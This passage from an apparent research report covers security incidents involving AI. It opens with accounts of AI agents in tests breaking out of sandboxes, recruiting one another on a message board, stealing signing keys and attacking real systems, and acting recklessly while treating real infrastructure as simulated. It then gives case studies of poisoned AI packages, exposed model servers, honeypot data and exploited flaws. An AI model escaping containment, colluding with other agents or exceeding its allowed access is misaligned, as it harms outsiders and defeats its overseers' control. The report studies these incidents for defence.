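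How often agents take harmful actions also depends on the model and its setup. In Anthropic's simulation of the malicious-package scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the harness and instructions from its products. In OpenAI's July tests, the agents also recruited one another, and each additional agent on the message board made it easier for the next to join in. A per-run rate doesn't account for this because it assumes that runs are independent.

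Developers run so many tests that even a rate as low as Anthropic's would be concerning. If each run independently had a 1 in 23,500 chance of ending in a break-in, 10,000 runs would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one break-in.

### Capability, segregation or alignment

OpenAI has stressed how capable its models were. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". In August the company called the episode a "warning shot" for the world.

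Horatau (2026), a security engineer, disagrees in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calling the case "a classic security isolation/segregation failure". OpenAI put agents trained to find vulnerabilities next to a service that had internet access, that all of them could write to, and that many of them logged into with the same credential. He notes that the message board required no hacking. People who design sandboxes for web browsers have long assumed that something will eventually break out, so they build further barriers and monitoring, which in his view OpenAI did not do.

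Horatau is right about the design. If the containers had shared no service with internet access, the agents could not have used the flaws in Artifactory to get out. OpenAI's decision to remove the proxy from the research environment altogether supports this. But he dismisses the models' part too quickly. OpenAI's staff closed the routes they knew about on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found another within about a day of the restart. Many companies have a shared proxy with undiscovered flaws, and most come to no harm because few of the people who can reach the proxy are able to find them. Here, thousands of test runs could reach the proxy, and some were able to find its flaws.

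On 19 July, agents regained administrator rights using key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the proxy. Horatau blames the clean-up after the first compromise for not removing it, but this criticism seems mistaken because OpenAI dates the theft of the signing key to 13 July, a week after that clean-up.

The argument from capability has much less support in the cases at Irregular. No model needed an unknown flaw to get out, and Irregular says that most leading models could easily exploit the real website. Anthropic's first explanation, on 30 July, reflected this. It described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude had believed that everything it attacked was part of the simulation.

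Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation. By the end of August it blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, and in September it set out the evidence. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that Claude was reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed what it could see. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own in the original run carried on attacking in most of its similar reruns.

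Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is compatible with the alignment findings, because the open connection made the break-ins possible, while the models' conduct affected how often they happened and how far they went. Better isolation alone would have prevented the incidents in the tests at OpenAI and Irregular. UK AISI, however, had chosen to allow internet access in its tests, so there was no misconfigured connection to repair. The model's restraint, a general security alert and an attentive maintainer protected outsiders.

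The public evidence about OpenAI's network comes almost entirely from OpenAI, so both sides of the argument about segregation rely on the company's description of its own systems. Horatau worked from OpenAI's technical report. Wijk and colleagues had six days at the company, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and their remit excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. They could not run the model that led the attack. They also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they say they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

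## Packages and build pipelines: case reports

Victims of a poisoned software package download and run it themselves, often automatically, so the intruder doesn't have to find their machines. Maintainers of several poisoned AI packages have published detailed accounts of how the intruders got in.

### From source code to installation

Most packages start in a source repository, usually on GitHub, where maintainers review and merge changes. For each new version, a build runner turns the source code into a package and uploads it to a public registry such as PyPI, using a publishing credential. An installer such as pip then downloads the package to a laptop, a server or another project's build runner.

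An intruder can enter at any of these steps. Someone who takes over a maintainer's GitHub account can change the source code or the build instructions. An outsider may get code onto the runner by proposing a change to the project or poisoning a tool that the runner uses. Someone who steals the publishing credential can upload a package directly, without touching the repository or the runner. Even someone with no access can register a name that installers will confuse with the real one.

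An API token for publishing packages works like a password, and anyone who has it can use it from anywhere until it is revoked. PyPI recommends replacing these tokens with Trusted Publishing, in which the registry issues a short-lived token that a thief would have to use right away. Trusted Publishing can also attach a signed record of how a package was published, so users can spot a release that did not come through the project's usual process.

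A package can run a build script during installation, and it can also include a start-up file. Python reads such files every time it starts and runs any instructions in them, so the package's code may run before anybody uses the package.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

The first compromise of LiteLLM, a package for working with many AI models, began when a criminal group known as TeamPCP poisoned Trivy, a popular vulnerability scanner, on 19 March 2026. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attackers rewrote the version labels on the component that runs Trivy in build pipelines, so that old labels pointed to a malicious release. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that they changed 75 of 76 labels. Projects that had used the same label for months would now get the attackers' code.

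LiteLLM's build runner used Trivy to scan LiteLLM's own software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three weaknesses that let the poisoned scanner steal the project's publishing credentials. First, all the build steps shared one environment. Second, that environment held the credentials for PyPI and the container registries as fixed values, so Trivy could read them even though it didn't need them. Third, the build did not pin Trivy to a known good version. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, present this account as their current understanding, not as a proven sequence.

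On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, straight to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They never changed LiteLLM's main source code, so a user who read the code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

The first version ran its malware only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. The second added a start-up file, so installing it was enough, as Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. The malware then ran the next time Python started, which on a busy machine is almost immediately.

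That start-up file also led to the attack's discovery. It launched a second copy of Python, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk reports that a developer named McMahon traced the problem on his own machine to LiteLLM and published his findings. PyPI received 13 reports, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. The malware might have stayed up much longer if the attackers had tested it better.

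Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, while Dholakia and Jaff give about 40 minutes and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46. PyPI also reports more downloads, over 119,000 compared with FutureSearch's 47,000. Those are about 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute, so the length of the window accounts for the gap. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. NHS England's record, cited in The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), also gives a longer window of about three hours.

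Many people downloaded the malicious versions in a short time because their software was set to install the newest release. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were set up this way. Many of those users may never have chosen LiteLLM themselves. FutureSearch found 2,337 other PyPI packages that depend on it, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

### From 119,000 downloads to one named victim

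Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, was the first organisation to say publicly that the attack had harmed it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts, states that the malware gave an intruder access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded personal data. PyPI had removed the packages within hours, but the intruder had access for most of a week.

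Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that the intruder also obtained some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The extortion group LAPSUS$ claimed about four terabytes of data, including source code and video interviews. Mercor's letter confirms a theft but not its size. The letter also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy better, so even a victim's formal notice can get details wrong.

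The SANS Internet Storm Center relays reports that the intruder first entered Mercor with a stolen credential for its private network. If so, the package supplied that credential, and investigators might differ on whether to record the entry as a supply-chain compromise or as the use of a valid account.

Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, but it had no obvious way of knowing the number at the time. Better evidence came in August from an archive of the attackers' stolen material, in which Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, found 433,909 files. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, 118,829 of these were copies of data from build runners, which Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 business domains. That is about 48 copies for each domain, so a count of machines or files can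 greatly overstate the number of organisations.

eSecurity Planet also reports an estimate, by the security company CloudSEK, that the attack may have exposed 434,000 build pipelines. This looks like the number of files under another name, because The CyberSec Guru describes CloudSEK's analysis as covering roughly 434,000 files. As that site points out, a stolen file linked to a company doesn't show that anyone used it to break in. The archive may also include material that TeamPCP stole through Trivy before it reached LiteLLM. The 2,488 domains are therefore best read as organisations with something to investigate.

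### LiteLLM, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build process and adopted Trusted Publishing. But on 21 October, its official pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM mistakenly put a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

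The master key gave access to an experimental platform where AI agents wrote code and proposed changes to LiteLLM's repositories. The platform needed a GitHub token to propose changes, and LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted one belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. On 10 October, 136 days after the mistake, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but this type of token bypasses the check.

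The attacker now controlled every repository. They added code to side branches to make the build runners expose their secrets, which included two engineers' tokens. The attacker could then propose a change under one stolen identity and approve it under another, so that it appeared to have been independently reviewed.

LiteLLM's remaining controls slowed the attacker, who tried to make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository but could not get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn the restriction off, which was more likely to attract attention. Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week, however, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to release fixes faster, so approval from any two engineers was enough, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

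The LiteLLM release went out at about 11:40 UTC. Staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the PyPI version was frozen by 13:23. The images stayed available in the container registry until 14:20 because the people with access to it were asleep.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense. Someone's credentials had clearly leaked, but no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

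In the March attack on LiteLLM, a signed record of origin would have helped an attentive user, because the malicious packages had not come from the official pipeline. In the October attack, the official pipeline built the malicious packages, so the record would have looked correct. A signature can prove which pipeline built a package, but not who controlled that pipeline. According to LiteLLM's incident log, the project stopped storing its release-signing key in November. An attacker can no longer steal that key, but the October attacker did not need to, because the pipeline signed the packages.

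### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics makes a widely used package for recognising objects in images. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions of it, which mined cryptocurrency on the machines that installed them.

The first weakness was in the project's automated build process on GitHub. Such a process can start when an outsider proposes a change. If the project has configured it badly, it runs with the project's own permissions and treats text written by the outsider as part of a command. The attacker used this access to poison the build cache, which stores files between jobs to save time. A later job building a genuine release took the poisoned files from the cache, so the malicious code again reached the package without appearing in the source code that users could read.

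The malicious Ultralytics version 8.3.41 stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). About three and a half hours after its removal, the pipeline produced 8.3.42, which was also malicious and stayed up for an hour.

On 7 December the attacker published two more versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the build process. This was possible because the project had not replaced publishing tokens that were already compromised (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). The first version stayed up for about eight hours.

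Ultralytics claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's system for signing packages. Gooding (2024), in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, calls the claim unfounded. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) states that the attackers did not exploit a flaw in PyPI and that the signed records made the attack easier to reconstruct.

One user noticed the compromise by comparing the published package with the code on GitHub, and another by seeing a processor running at full load. Mining is hard to hide, but malware that copies credentials and then stops may leave nothing for a user to see. In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) describe the victims only as potentially numerous.

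### PyTorch: a confused name and a reused machine

An older case, from December 2022, involved no stolen credential. PyTorch's nightly builds, the experimental versions its developers release every day, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server without registering the name on PyPI. Someone else registered it there, and pip, which checked both places, installed the PyPI copy. This kind of mistake is known as dependency confusion.

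PyTorch's developers reported that people who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip from 25 to 30 December received the stranger's package. It collected login keys and other files from the user's home directory, but only if a program loaded it, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable release was unaffected. BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported more than 2,300 downloads, and PyTorch did not name any victims in its notice. The person responsible said the package was security research that had gone too far. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI.

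The following summer, security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan entered PyTorch's build system by another route. Stawinski's *Playing with Fire* (2024) describes how they first got PyTorch to accept a trivial correction, which made them past contributors. PyTorch's settings allowed past contributors' proposed changes to run on its test machines without approval. The researchers left a program on a self-hosted runner that PyTorch reused between jobs, then took credentials from more privileged jobs that ran there later. They could have used these credentials to tamper with PyTorch's releases.

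They reported the problem instead, so the case has no victims and is not evidence of how often criminals try the same thing. But it shows that a stranger could have reached one of the most widely used AI libraries by correcting a typo. Researchers at the security company Praetorian found a similar weakness in the runners of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

### Attacks that spread by themselves

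TeamPCP used what it stole from Trivy to get into LiteLLM. Since September 2025, attackers have automated this step. Malware known as Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, by using any publishing tokens it found on a maintainer's machine to release infected versions of that maintainer's other packages.

A variant reached the French AI company Mistral on 11 May 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the attack describes malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them Mistral's official Python package. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that package. The package counts cannot be compared with counts of downloads or victims.

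In August 2025, attackers added malware to Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. The malware prompted AI coding assistants on developers' machines to search for valuable files.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | First weakness | Time available | Downloads | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Poisoned scanner on a build runner | 2 h 32 min (PyPI) or about 40 min (Dholakia and Jaff) | 119,000 (PyPI) or 47,000 (FutureSearch) | Mercor |
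| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Exposed key that nobody cancelled | 1 h 43 min on PyPI, 2 h 40 min as a container image | 49,000 from PyPI (Wiz) | No organisation by 26 October |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Build process open to outsiders | About 12 h, 1 h and 8 h for three of the four versions | Unknown | Individual users, no named organisation |
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | Unregistered package name | About five days | Over 2,300 (BleepingComputer) | None named |

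None of these attackers needed a flaw in the AI software, so a vulnerability scan of LiteLLM's or PyTorch's code would have missed all four cases. In the March case, the attackers got in through a vulnerability scanner.

Incomplete clean-up enabled or worsened two of the cases. LiteLLM's maintainers knew in May which key they had exposed, and Ultralytics lost control of its package again two days after removing the first malicious versions. Both teams dealt with the visible problem (a file in a repository, a package on PyPI) but left a working credential within the attacker's reach.

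Popularity and automatic updating affect the damage from a malicious package more than how long it is available. The PyTorch package was up for almost 50 times as long as the March versions of LiteLLM, by PyPI's timing, but had about a fiftieth of the downloads. Even an unknown package gets some downloads, as happened when Claude published one during a test.

The first foothold also depends on whose systems are being described. Attackers got into LiteLLM in March through a poisoned scanner, and into Mercor through LiteLLM. Counting compromised projects gives a handful of cases and suggests that build runners and stray keys are the problem, while counting the organisations downstream could give thousands of cases, all with the same cause.

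### Are AI projects hit more often?

Little in the March campaign suggests that TeamPCP was looking for AI companies. The group started with a security scanner and also poisoned the Python package of Telnyx, a communications company. The poisoned Telnyx package stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's. Before the LiteLLM attack, a taunting message reproduced by BoostSecurity hinted at a target in terms of its popularity, as a project with more than 35,000 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. Similarly, Mistral's package was one of more than 170 in the May attack.

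There is only weak evidence that the Ultralytics attacker wanted AI developers' expensive GPUs. The attacker installed XMRig, a mining program that works mainly on CPUs, and the overload a user noticed was on a CPU.

The October attack, by contrast, was specific to AI work. The attacker got in through a platform for coding agents, which had far more permissions than it needed. Inside LiteLLM's systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models, and afterwards tested stolen cloud accounts for access to more models. Access to AI models is expensive and easy to resell, so a package that is installed alongside the keys for several of them is worth more to a thief than an equally popular package for drawing charts.

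Reporting probably exaggerates the difference. LiteLLM, which accounts for two of the four cases in the table, is unusually open about its incidents. Its incident log has 17 posts, many of them about ordinary software faults such as a memory leak. A less open company with the same history would have left a much shorter record. Journalists also have more reason to cover an attack when the victim's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic.

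A fair test would compare the share of AI packages that attackers took over in a given year with the share for other packages of similar popularity. The raw number of malicious packages on PyPI would not measure this. People create 700 to 800 projects there every day, and most of the malware arrives as new packages, many with names that imitate real ones, rather than through takeovers of established projects.

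## Exposed model servers and gateways: internet scans and honeypots

Unlike someone who poisons a package, an attacker who targets servers has to find them first. Search engines for internet-connected machines make that easy, and breaking into a server with no password takes little skill. Researchers use the same search engines to count open servers, and they put decoy servers, called honeypots, online to see who connects. They have published many figures from this work, but few are counts of intrusions.

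### What a stranger can do with an open server

Among model servers, Ollama is meant for people's own hardware, vLLM for services with many simultaneous users, and LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, for models that take images as well as text. Anyone who can reach an unprotected model server can use the model at the owner's expense. On Ollama, they can also delete the owner's models or download new ones to the server. This lets attackers abuse the service but gives them little foothold, because they cannot run their own programs on the machine unless the server software also has a flaw.

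Other exposed AI software gives attackers more access. Anyone who finds an open Ray cluster can run code on it. Langflow and Flowise let people build agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Some blocks hold keys for model providers and others run code, so a person who can edit the agent can often use the keys and run code.

MCP servers connect models to outside tools, and the risk of exposing one depends on those tools. According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), an MCP server that an AI application starts on its own machine stays inside the application's trust boundary. An MCP server on the network needs the same access controls as any other web service. If one of its tools runs system commands, an outsider who can call that tool can run commands too.

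Gateways such as LiteLLM are valuable to attackers mainly for the keys they store. LiteLLM's master key is the administrator's password, and setting it also turns authentication on, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). Before version 1.82.0, a gateway that started without a master key treated every visitor as an administrator. Administrators can read the stored keys for every model provider and see the prompts and replies that pass through the gateway.

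They may also be able to get into the owner's cloud account. LiteLLM lets administrators create routes that forward requests to any address, without checking whether the address is internal. Wiz used such a route to collect cloud credentials from the metadata service, the same kind of service that gave the agents at Hugging Face a machine's identity. The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this in a real attack. LiteLLM's developers have not changed the feature because they regard administrators as trusted. Their security policy also excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a master key.

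A dispute over CVE-2026-59821, a flaw in LiteLLM's guardrails, involves the same assumption. Wiz showed that the flaw lets an attacker run code with the highest permissions inside the gateway's container. LiteLLM rated its severity 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker must already have a highly privileged account. Both descriptions are accurate, but on an older gateway with no master key, every visitor had such an account.

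### Counting open Ollama servers

Companies such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA connect to addresses all over the internet and store the replies. Researchers then search these replies for signs of a particular program, such as its usual port number or a phrase from its web page.

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 12,000 to 175,000. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 that answered without authentication in February 2026. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gives nearly 20,000 from Shodan's index and cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found 152,137 over 362 days. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys, counted 175,108 over 293 days.

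The totals collected over many months include every server that was ever visible. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts only once. The 13% that it saw more than 100 times, about 23,000 hosts, accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. This stable group is not much larger than Shodan's count, so 12,000 to 23,000 open Ollama servers at any one time seems a fair estimate. Some of the other hosts may be duplicates. More than half of the hosts were on telecom networks of the kind that serve homes, where a machine's address often changes and a scanner would then record the same machine as a new host.

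Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 155,423 Ollama services through FOFA on a single date, 20 April 2025. This is close to the totals from the long studies, perhaps because an index like FOFA keeps records of servers that have since gone offline. Ollama services answered a little over 35% of the requests the researchers sent without credentials, which would fit that explanation.

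| Source | Period | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers answering without authentication | 12,269 |
| Shodan, cited by Elzer and colleagues | 2026 | Entries in a search index | Nearly 20,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, cited by Elzer and colleagues | 362 days | Every server seen at least once | 152,137 |
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | Entries in a search index | 155,423 |
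| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Every server seen at least once | 175,108 |

The headline total in Hou and colleagues' study, 320,102 "public-facing LLM services", is less useful. One of the 15 programs it covers is FastAPI, a general tool for building web services that many companies use for work unrelated to AI. The same search found only 6,077 vLLM servers.

The sources also disagree about who is at fault for the exposure. Hou and colleagues write that Ollama is open to the internet by default. SentinelLABS says it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until someone changes a setting. Both say that an open server requires no password, and LeakIX adds that Ollama's maintainers do not plan to require one. If SentinelLABS is right, whoever set up an open server chose to open it, though perhaps carelessly.

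SentinelLABS considers tool use the most serious risk in its data because over 48% of the hosts advertised it. This probably overstates the danger, since the advertisement means only that the model can generate tool calls. A separate program has to execute them, and a scan of the model server can't show whether one exists.

### Gateways and tool servers

In February 2026, Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan and tried the example master key from LiteLLM's setup guide on them. The key worked on 294 (9.6%). Of these, 191 had no key set and would have accepted any key, while the other 103 still used the example, which the guide tells operators to replace before any real use.

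A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, about 28 times as many as in February, but Wiz thinks most of them were honeypots or test systems. The February rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the August gateways were open to the example key. Nobody has published a usable count since February. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that Wiz finds LiteLLM in roughly a third of cloud environments, though that share includes gateways that outsiders can't reach.

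Counts of tool servers also shrink on closer inspection. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports over 21,000 MCP servers detectable on the public internet, based on sources that include package indexes and code-sharing sites as well as internet scans. In July 2026 the researchers confirmed that 640 servers, about 3% of that number, were in production. They tested 414 of these and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting.

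Of the servers tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting access to online services. Some of these may have had other protection, such as a simple key, and some servers offer only public information. More worryingly, the confirmed servers offered 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls, although one server can offer many of them.

The researchers also found that 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, which they take as a sign of rapid deployment without security review. Short tests by developers or servers moving to a new address would produce the same pattern. In any case, any list of exposed tool servers is out of date within a week.

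### What visitors did to the decoys

The most detailed public figures on attacks against model servers come from the honeypot that Elzer and colleagues built at the Technical University of Denmark. It imitates Ollama's replies without running a model. They put four copies online, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. One copy in each place gave fixed answers, while the other kept track of a visitor's earlier requests and could do simple sums.

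Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the four decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests were only queries about which version was running or which models were available. Most of the prompts were trivial, such as a multiplication or a request to repeat a number, and were probably meant to check for a working model. The team does not count every request as an attack, because some visitors were doubtless researchers or search engines like Shodan.

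A small part of the traffic was plainly hostile. Some visitors tried to steal private files, including cloud credentials and login keys, or to install cryptocurrency miners. Others tried to make the server contact internal addresses. Only 45 source addresses, under 2% of the total, sent requests to download a model. More than half of these 3,832 requests used names that suggested the sender was testing whether the command worked.

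The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of everything the team recorded. The two simpler decoys received 203,303 requests and the two more realistic ones 87,584, but about the same number of addresses visited each pair. The researchers attribute the difference to automated programs that kept retrying. If a company counted each request as an attack, it could have reported more than twice as many attacks with the simpler decoys as with the realistic ones, from the same population of visitors.

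Wiz runs decoys of a wider range of software, including LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise and Ollama. Its account, *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, describes the attackers' methods in detail, including prompts meant to make agents run commands. It doesn't give the number of attacks on any product, so it can't show which of these programs attackers try most. Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy Flowise server and watched one intruder steal the server's credentials and try to misuse its agent.

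These decoys record attackers who try every address they can find, but someone targeting a particular company has no reason to visit them. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for material about one test, so no decoy Ollama server would have recorded them. A single decoy also misses many indiscriminate visitors. In the Danish study, 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys.

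We also can't tell from these reports whether AI software attracts more attacks than other software with an open port. Decoys of AI software will record attacks on AI software, but none of the reports compares them with a decoy of something else, such as an ordinary web shop, on a neighbouring address. The security companies that run these decoys usually sell products to protect against the attacks they find.

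### Two flaws in LiteLLM

Attackers used two flaws against Wiz's decoy gateways. The first, CVE-2026-59822, was in how LiteLLM authenticated visitors who asked to use the tools connected to the gateway. If a visitor's access token failed the check, LiteLLM created a blank user record and continued instead of refusing the request. The record contained no restrictions, so the rest of the program gave visitors full access to the tools whatever token they sent, even a single character.

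The second flaw, CVE-2026-42271, allowed command injection, in which an outsider's input reaches the operating system as a command. LiteLLM lets users test the settings for a tool server before saving them. Some tool servers are programs that the gateway starts itself, so their settings include the command that starts them. LiteLLM ran this command without checking it. The attackers supplied one that installed a miner and then answered as a real tool server would, so the test appeared to succeed.

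Wiz points out that any program that tests a tool server by running a command from its settings has the same weakness if an attacker can reach the test. A check can limit which commands are allowed or who may start the test, but the feature still has to run a command to work.

Exploiting the command-injection flaw normally requires a login. On some installations, attackers can get around this requirement by also exploiting CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the web component Starlette that weakens the login check. According to Wiz, other researchers have linked use of this combination to the Qilin ransomware group.

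### Intrusions into real systems

Microsoft (2026) investigated three intrusions into working systems. One was into a LiteLLM gateway, and Microsoft has high confidence that the intruder came in through the gateway's exposed interface, probably by combining the two flaws just described. The intruder copied keys and passwords from the gateway's settings, then used one of those passwords to copy more keys from the gateway's database. They also installed a miner, removed entries that would have restarted other people's miners, and left themselves a way to log in again.

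In another case, the target was RAGFlow, which lets models search an organisation's documents. The RAGFlow server first contacted an outside address that the intruder had supplied, and several days later the intruder ran code on the server. Microsoft has low confidence about which flaw allowed this, because several known ones would fit. Microsoft saw no cryptocurrency miner, but the intruder altered RAGFlow to send them a copy of any new model provider key that someone entered.

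The remaining case involved Kestra, a general tool for automating tasks. The intruder probably got past its login through CVE-2026-49869. Kestra runs whatever tasks its users define, so the intruder then defined a task that ran their own commands, without needing another flaw. Kestra could also control the other containers on its host, which let the intruder read those containers' secrets before starting to mine.

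These three intrusions are better evidence than attacks on decoys that attackers get into AI systems this way. But Microsoft does not state how many intrusions it reviewed or how it picked these three, so its report does not show how common such intrusions are.

In another case, the attacker seems to have got in through an ordinary remote login, although it looks like an attack on a gateway. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays an account by the security company Darktrace of a cloud machine called "LiteLLM-Proxy", which was mining cryptocurrency on 12 June and had access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes what appears to be the same case, in which the attacker guessed the password of an exposed SSH service, the standard way to log in to a remote machine. The same attack would have worked on a machine with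 no AI software.

In August 2026 attackers were also exploiting a critical flaw in MLflow, a program that tracks experiments and trained models. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) describes the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send requests on their behalf. The server can reach internal addresses that the outsider cannot, and some of those addresses supply credentials.

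In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been running code on exposed Ray clusters since September 2023, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency. Ray's developers disputed that its lack of authentication was a vulnerability. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which the attackers spread their miner through Ray's own system for distributing jobs.

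### Mining, model access and keys

Nearly all of these records involve mining. It pays a little on almost any machine, so it suits attackers who break into whatever they find. Its presence therefore isn't evidence that they care about AI. Mining is also easy to notice, as it was with the Ultralytics packages, so it probably makes up a larger share of known cases than of all cases.

Some attackers clearly knew what they had found. On LiteLLM decoys, Wiz saw them read the master key from the running program's memory, because it was not in any file on the disk. They also queried the gateway to find out which company's model it was connected to. An attacker who knows that can decide whether to steal the key, run models at the victim's expense or leave. On a Langflow decoy, an intruder hid a miner in a folder named like the one that Anthropic's coding tool creates, which an administrator of an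 AI server would expect to see.

Elzer and colleagues found only 19 prompts on prohibited subjects, such as drug manufacture, among more than 56,000 requests to run a model on the Danish honeypots. In 172 requests, visitors told the model to pretend to be a more capable one, perhaps so that somebody could sell access to it under that model's name. In another 27 cases, visitors tried to create a model whose instructions contained a request for a Bitcoin donation.

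The RAGFlow intruder used the most patient method. Copying the stored keys would have been quicker, but the owner could have cancelled them all at once. Because the intruder had altered the program, they would also have received any replacement keys.

### From disclosure to first attack

Once developers announce a flaw, owners have to install the fix before attackers work out how to exploit it. The widely repeated claim that attackers reached LMDeploy within 13 hours of the announcement comes from a single decoy, described in Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026). The exact time was 12 hours and 31 minutes.

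LMDeploy accepts image URLs and fetches the images for the model to process. It did not check whether a URL was internal, which made this another case of server-side request forgery. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, using the image loader to try to steal cloud credentials and then to look for databases and other services on the same machine.

Sysdig measured the time to the attack from 15:04 UTC on 21 April 2026, when the notice appeared in GitHub's main database of security advisories. LMDeploy's developers had already published it on their project's page on 18 April. Sysdig leaves out that earlier date because such pages are hard to search, so an attacker would have had to be watching the project. Starting from 21 April is reasonable for measuring how fast attackers react to a prominent notice, but an owner who followed the project closely had about 84 hours to act before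 the attack.

The true interval could also be shorter than the 12 hours and 31 minutes Sysdig measured. The company set up its decoy only after the advisory came out, and the decoy could record only attacks on itself, so it would have missed any earlier attacks on real LMDeploy servers. The figure also comes from one decoy and one attacker, so it can't be treated as an average.

No attack code was public at the time. The advisory named the affected file and explained which check was missing, and Sysdig argues that a language model can turn such a description into a working attack. That is plausible, but the recorded session doesn't show how this attacker developed the exploit. Wiz reports that attackers often begin before a flaw has a CVE, as soon as the fix appears in an open-source project's code.

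### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

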